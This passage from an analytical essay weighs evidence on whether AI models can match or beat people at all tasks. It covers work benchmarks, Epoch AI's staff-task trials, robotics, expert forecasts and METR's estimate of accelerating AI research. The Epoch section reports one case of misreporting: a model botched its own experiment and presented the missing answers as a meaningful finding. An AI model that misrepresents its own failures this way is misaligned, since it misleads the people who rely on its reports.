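That is good evidence that the model did better than a typical experienced professional on these tasks. It doesn't show that the model would beat the best professionals, since each comparison was with a single person's work. An average over 44 occupations can also hide some in which the model usually loses.

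### How 71% and 2.5% can both be right

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, though with different settings for how long it could reason.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Past freelance work | Written by professionals for the test |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Typical product | 3D models, video, audio, designs | Documents, spreadsheets, slides |
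| Question for the judges | Would a client accept this as at least as good? | Which is better, or is it a tie? |
| GPT-5.2's score | 2.5% | 71% |

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the types of files involved. An agent can read its own report and correct it, but to correct an animation it has to watch it, and tests have also found weaknesses in agents' visual perception. Mazeika and colleagues note that many failures occurred because agents couldn't check their own work, particularly in architecture and game development.

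The freelance projects also tend to have more parts, and one bad part can make the whole project unacceptable. One client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, which took a freelancer 60 hours. If a model does each part of a ten-part project acceptably 83% of the time, and the parts are independent, the whole project will be acceptable only about 16% of the time. This is also a reason to expect fast progress, because raising the rate for each part from 83% to 93% would triple the rate for the whole project, to 48%.

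Task length alone doesn't fully explain low scores. Brand and Burnham also reviewed APEX-Agents, a test of work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Its tasks take experts only two hours on average, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30%. The test's designers had revised the tasks to make them harder for models and added irrelevant files to the folders.

The kinds of work left out of the Remote Labor Index could have raised or lowered its scores. The index excludes content writing because AI could already do many writing jobs. If writing made up a fifth of the index and Fable 5 succeeded at 90% of it, the model's overall score would be 31%. But the index also excludes work that requires talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see the results, and an agent might well do worse at that work.

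Human parity on the index is somewhere below 100%, though surely far above 16%. The index has no score for a second freelancer given the same brief, but a second professional would sometimes produce something worse than the original, particularly since the first had chosen which past work to sell.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticize GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their own test has 206 tasks in fields where they expect leading models to matter most, such as chip design and finance, and leaves out government and real estate. That choice makes sense for an investor, but a test of whether models can match people at *all* tasks should focus on the fields developers have little reason to target, because weaknesses are likely to last longest there.

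GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both give the necessary information at the start and allow no questions. Brand and Burnham conclude that even perfect scores wouldn't show that AI could take over whole professions. They expect workers to spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

### Six models at Epoch AI

Epoch AI ran trials closer to ordinary employment by giving models its own staff's work. One researcher had tried this earlier, in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, and the AI failed every task. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced a larger version in *The Epoch Brief*, with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

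In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

The missing 35% often contained the hardest part of the job. In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still crammed too much into a chart. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the requirements were clearer.

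In November Epoch tested six models again, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard for an employee, even though those two were at the top of Epoch's benchmark-based capabilities index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

The test is small, and Epoch both wrote the requirements and judged the work. Its staff have also had months of feedback on what their colleagues want, which a newly hired expert would lack. Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and now partly automates that step. Models therefore fail every remaining task partly because of how Epoch chooses them. The number of tasks Epoch has to remove will be a better sign of progress.

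Wider use is consistent with AI being a partial substitute for human workers. In polling described in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 report written with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects on the platform have larger budgets and involve more hours. This doesn't show that AI creates work for freelancers, since larger projects may be more likely to involve AI, but it does suggest that clients who want AI often still want a person to use it.

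### Moravec's paradox

A model could pass all these tests and still be unable to make a bed. Moravec's paradox is the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation, in *Mind Children* (1988), that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old.

Moravec's explanation was that animals have been evolving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People find it easy to walk across a cluttered room because their brains do an enormous amount of work unnoticed. Algebra is harder for them because they have hardly evolved to do it, not because it requires more computation.

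The paradox is a summary of what computers could do by the 1980s, not a law, and some of its examples are out of date, since software now recognizes objects in photographs very well. But the paradox has a second basis for foundation models, because data on physical skills is scarce. A recipe calls for cracking two eggs but leaves out how hard to hold them and how to adjust when one starts to slip, because every reader already knows. Video shows how the fingers move, but not how hard they press or what they feel, and a robot with different hands can't copy the movement exactly.

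The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated in *Good old-fashioned engineering can close the 100,000-year "data gap" in robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text that large language models learn from. In 2024, the robotics start-up Physical Intelligence trained its first general model, π0, on about 10,000 hours of robot data, or a little over one year.

Developers can create the missing data by having people control robots remotely while the robots record every movement, and by having robots already at work record their own successes and failures. Simulation is much cheaper where the physics is simple enough. A drone called Swift learned to race in simulation and won 15 of 25 races against human champions (Kaufmann et al., *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). Cloth, food and wet dishes are much harder to simulate than a drone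 in flight.

So internet data helps a robot but can't give it everything it needs. Developers often start with a model pretrained on web text and images, which may already have learned that a greasy pan needs soap, and then train it on robot data so that it can scrub the pan. Because it needs robot data, this approach fits only a loose reading of the claim about foundation models.

### A factory, a simulator and a kitchen

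The highest recent success rate, 96%, comes from the most predictable setting, a factory production line. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines. *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, which announced a new robot model on 10 November 2026, reports the result.

The robot did real work in a factory, but only one narrow kind, and the developer reported the result itself. A factory can put parts in the same place every time, but objects in a family kitchen move around. At a 96% success rate, a robot that handled 500 parts in a shift would fail 20 times, and a person might have to step in each time. Showing that the robot is superhuman would require comparing its speed and error rate with those of an experienced packer on the same line.

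General-purpose language models can now also control robots. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. With so few episodes, its true success rate could be from about 51% to 71%.

The result is relevant to breadth because the same model also writes code and proves theorems, whereas most robots run on specialized software. But a simulated robot never wears out, and its surroundings behave only as programmed, so a policy that works in simulation can fail on a real floor that is slightly more slippery than the simulated one. A robot that fails at four in ten tasks is also far from matching an average person, let alone a skilled one.

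Housework often requires handling unfamiliar objects delicately. In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence tested its robots on challenge tasks proposed by another roboticist, such as making a peanut butter sandwich, turning a sock right side out and washing a greasy frying pan. The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average. A comparison model trained on web data, with no previous robot training, almost never completed a task, even after practising on the same examples. This supports the view that internet data can't replace experience of movement.

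The 52% figure is a year old, and robots have probably improved since. It may also overstate how capable robots were at the time, because the company had given its model extra training on each task. By contrast, a person who can wash a frying pan can usually wash a baking tray without further examples. The tasks were chores that most adults can do, so even 100% would not have been superhuman.

Hardware may cause some of the failures in tests like these. If a gripper is too wide to fit inside a sleeve, no model can use it to turn the sleeve inside out. The cause of a failure doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether AI can replace a tailor, but it matters when judging foundation models, because a model might already be good enough to control a better hand than anyone has built. The best test would be to have people operate the same robot remotely. If they succeeded where the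 model failed, the failure would be due to the model and not the hardware.

### Work that people want a person to do

Computers have outplayed the best chess players since the late 1990s, but people still follow the human world championship. Spectators want to see what a person can do under pressure, which a stronger machine can't show them. Similarly, a defendant may want a jury of fellow citizens, and someone who has been wronged wants an apology from the person responsible. One view is that people in such cases care partly about who does the task, so no improvement in the model will help.

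The opposing view is that many such preferences are really about quality and will fade as machines improve, and there is some evidence for this. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers and colleagues (2023) took 195 medical questions from a public internet forum and asked health professionals to compare a doctor's answer with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. The professionals preferred ChatGPT's answer 78.6% of the time and rated it as more empathetic. This shows that a machine can sound caring, but not how the doctors treat their own patients, since they were writing short replies to strangers, probably in their spare time.

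However, a blind comparison hides whether a reply came from a person, which is what the first view considers important. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) tested the effect of that information separately in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*. People wrote about a difficult situation and received a reply. Replies written by AI made them feel more heard than replies written by other people, but they felt less heard when they believed that a reply came from AI. Both views therefore have some support.

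When people prefer a human chess opponent or an apology from a human, that seems to be a matter of taste unrelated to the model's ability, since it can play the moves or write the words. In therapy, the preference can affect how well the model does the job, because the purpose is to make the patient better. If patients confide less in a machine, or stop coming once they learn what it is, it will cure fewer of them. That would make it a worse therapist by the measure that matters to the patient, even if experts who read the transcripts rate its replies above any human therapist's.

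The effect could also be the opposite, since some people may find it easier to confess something shameful to a machine. And preferences can change as people get used to a technology, so a result from 2024 is weak evidence about patients in 2040. In a fair trial, researchers would have to tell patients who or what was treating them, and then measure how many recovered.

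## What experts predict and how earlier predictions fared

Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the nearest thing to evidence about the next ten or twenty years is what informed people expect. Researchers have asked thousands of them for their predictions.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known survey, conducted in late 2023 with 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The researchers asked one group when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. That group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. They asked the other group the same question about every *occupation*, and its combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

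The two dates should be close, because an occupation consists of tasks. Both groups were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore roles that call for a human, such as jury service. Slow adoption therefore can't explain the 69-year gap. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suspect the wording of the questions. One likely reason is that the occupation group also had to estimate dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, and picturing a hard job brings more obstacles to mind than reading "every task" in the abstract.

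In a similar survey a year earlier, the forecasts were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so some change was reasonable, but a 48-year shift in the forecast for occupations suggests that many respondents had no firm view to begin with. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part.

In a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, published in a March 2025 panel report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This doesn't show when they expected AGI, because someone who expected it within ten years but thought it needed one new idea would also have answered "unlikely". The result also depends on whether respondents counted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning as a current approach, since it had barely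 reached the public by then.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel called LEAP, made up of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

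The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it lowers the chance by 2050 to roughly 40%, and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047 if it happened.

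Even this definition requires much less than superhuman performance across all human tasks, since it allows a system to fail at a tenth of the tasks, does not compare it with the best specialist and excludes physical work.

The question also asks panelists to predict what other panelists will say, which had already made an earlier result ambiguous. In 2025 the institute asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of the world at the end of 2030. The answer was 23%, and the institute later reworded its description of the result after readers objected, according to the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. A panelist could have answered 23% because they saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, or because they were certain that progress would be moderate but expected 23% of the panel to misjudge it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting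 Research Institute's…* (2025) adds that even the slowest scenario offered was close to AGI, so panelists who expected progress to stall had no suitable choice.

An average also hides wide disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compared five groups of forecasters and found that all had shortened their estimates in recent years, but judged none of them especially reliable.

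### Forecasts that were too slow

The accuracy of past forecasts is some guide to how reliable current ones are. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own and other people's predictions against 18 months of progress. The table combines some of his results with forecasts from the LEAP panel and Cotra.

| Forecast | Who made it, and when | What happened |
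|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | Over 1,000 AI researchers (median), December 2024 | September 2026 |
| 60% chance that AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | LEAP experts (median), 2025 | September 2026 |
| 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd, 2025 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
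| 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | LEAP experts (median), spring 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | Cotra, January 2026 | About 12 hours in February |

Cotra had given only a 20% chance of a horizon above about 40 hours. By early March, Cotra considered the forecast much too low and expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. Its measured horizon was still only half the forecast, with ten months left in the year, so Cotra was judging by the pace of progress.

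Todd blames two mistakes for his own misses. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast a point between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as trivial, though on a steady trend it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Earlier forecasts also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions scored in the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both underestimated AI performance on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

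Some forecasts have been fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found only one large miss on benchmarks, a cybersecurity test on which the median forecast was 20 points too low. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. People have underestimated models' scores on difficult tests, but they haven't clearly underestimated how fast models would take over whole jobs. Forecasts about jobs are at least as relevant to a claim about *all* tasks as forecasts about test scores.

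### Limits that fell and dates that passed

Models have since done some of the things that sceptics said they would not do. In a 2022 interview, LeCun gave the example of an object on a table, which everyone knows will move when someone pushes the table. He thought no text spelled this out, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. Todd recounts that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in July 2025 the kind of progress in mathematics that followed, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

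The programmer George Hotz had expected AI progress to level off because the training data was mediocre, but in *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (geohot, 2026) he calls that view "dumb". He says the latest models write small pieces of code better than he does, and he thinks he should have foreseen that developers would fix their training environments.

Optimists have been wrong about dates too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September, and only one had come true, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In the other four, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei that it would write 90% of code in 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site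 picks the most prominent predictions, which tend to be bold, so one in five probably understates how accurate optimists are in general.

Todd's rule of thumb is that what AI company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months. Amodei's prediction about code fits this rule, because many teams have since reached roughly the level he predicted. Hinton's prediction about radiologists does not fit. Software became good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists, whose job includes much more than reading scans.

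The most detailed optimistic forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026. The scenario's predicted pace was too fast, but it was far closer than most surveys.

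### Letting AI find the missing methods

The most ambitious forecasts assume that AI systems will soon invent better training methods, not that today's methods can teach every skill. AI research is mostly programming and experiments, and many of its results are quick to check, so models should master it before therapy or carpentry. Large numbers of automated researchers could then look for ways to learn the remaining skills, and each improved model would help build the next.

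In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, says he expects systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was the better part of a decade away. He doesn't think current models are close to that level. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says it is "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because it lacks basic abilities to learn. His forecast depends on AI finding a way to supply those abilities.

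People are the best evidence that methods for learning efficiently from little data exist. A trainee therapist becomes competent after seeing perhaps a few hundred patients and reading a tiny fraction of the text used to train a language model. Hotz also points out how little data the brain gets. A machine that learned as efficiently wouldn't need a set of correct answers or a million attempts for every task.

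Even a faster, automated researcher would have to wait for some experiments. Testing whether a new training method produces good AI therapists, for example, would require following patients for months. And if the method that finally worked were nothing like pretraining on internet data, the resulting system would count as a foundation model trained on internet-scale data only in the loosest sense.

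### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best outside evidence on whether this process has begun. It found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and compared progress since October 2025 with the period from March 2024. They would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

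On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the speed-up was 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. The speed-up fell to 1.4 when all developers' models were included. METR suggests this figure may be lower because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

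METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). With the figure for all developers, the same calculation gives only 1.3. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed so much of METR's evidence to keep it from other developers. The missing parts include estimates of progress in methods and details of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR had the right to disclose the cuts and did, which makes the report more credible than a company's own announcement. But readers still largely have to trust METR on the 80% estimate.

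The result surprised many specialists. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump in the spring and otherwise no change of pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models Anthropic hasn't released.

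### Will the loop sustain itself?

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Suppose, for example, that each advance that would take a year at the old pace makes AI good enough to double the pace of research. After the first doubling, the next advance takes six months, the one after that takes three months, then six weeks, and so on. These later advances together never take more than twelve months. No real process can speed up without limit, so the example shows only that progress could become extremely fast before something stopped it.

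The example assumes that each step is as easy as the last, but Naam (2026) argues in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the steps get much harder. He argues that each advance uses up easy discoveries, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to avoid slowing down. He concludes that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone produce runaway growth.

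In the simplest model of such a loop, one unit of improvement leads, through faster research, to *r* further units, and each of those to *r* more. The total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r), as long as r is below 1.

At r = 1, the loop sustains itself. Naam's shortfall would put r between 0.1 and 0.2, so AI's help would add 11% to 25% to progress. METR's figures imply a speed-up by a factor of 1.7, which would put r at about 0.4. This model is much cruder than Naam's, but it puts METR's r at least twice as high as Naam's and less than half as high as a self-sustaining loop requires.

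So the disagreement is about whether r will rise. It should rise as agents take over work that still needs people, and fall as discoveries get harder and experiments use up the available computing power. One of Naam's arguments, made five weeks before METR published, was that nobody could see a runaway acceleration. That argument is weaker now, although a doubling of pace is not a runaway acceleration. Naam also acknowledged that he might be underestimating AI, as other forecasters have.

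The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reacted strongly to METR's report. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group shortened its dates only slightly in August. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. At that point a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks and be able to automate all white-collar work.

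Of these forecasts, that one comes closest to predicting superhuman performance across all tasks, though it covers white-collar work and not physical work. The group's simpler methods predicted a superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and its full model predicted one in February 2027 when matched to METR's estimate. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the methods extrapolate data from the same company. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of the speed-up the group now infers. The forecasters deserve credit for reporting this, but a model that gave such low odds in August is a shaky basis for predicting dates in 2027.

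### What would prove each of them wrong

Few people on either side now dispute that AI is becoming far more capable. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams distinguishes the direction of change in AI from its speed and scale. The positions below differ mostly on speed and method, and some are much easier to test than others.

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that "powerful AI", meaning AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could be one or two years away. He added that it could take considerably longer, so no particular date would prove him wrong. Altman was more specific in October 2025, when he set OpenAI the goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company says it reached the first milestone, a research "intern", on time. It will have missed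 the 2028 goal if its agents still need people to choose and correct their research that spring.

LeCun expects a different design to replace the current kind of language model. In January 2025 he predicted that within three to five years nobody sensible would use the current kind as the central part of an AI system. He will have been wrong if the leading systems of 2030 still have one at their core. Sutton argued in a September 2025 interview with Patel that language models are a dead end because they have no real goals and don't learn from the consequences of what they do. He set no date, but his claim can be tested by whether systems that learn mainly from experience overtake those that start from human text.

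At the end of 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a layperson's description, writing a Pulitzer-quality book and turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Models already seem close to doing the last of these, while the result for the book will depend on the judges' taste. A list fixed in advance is a better test than arguing afterwards about what someone meant by "understanding".

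Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. A clear win for AI in a fair contest at either task would refute the prediction.

Narayanan has since responded to a chart of how much of its research work Anthropic has automated. He points out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and ship new versions only moderately faster. He expects the same in research, because people can hand AI the tasks they understand well enough to specify but must still do the essential work between tasks, which is hard to write down. He predicts that even automating every task in most cognitive jobs would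 bring no sudden change. He would be proved wrong if an AI company sent its researchers home and then made faster progress.
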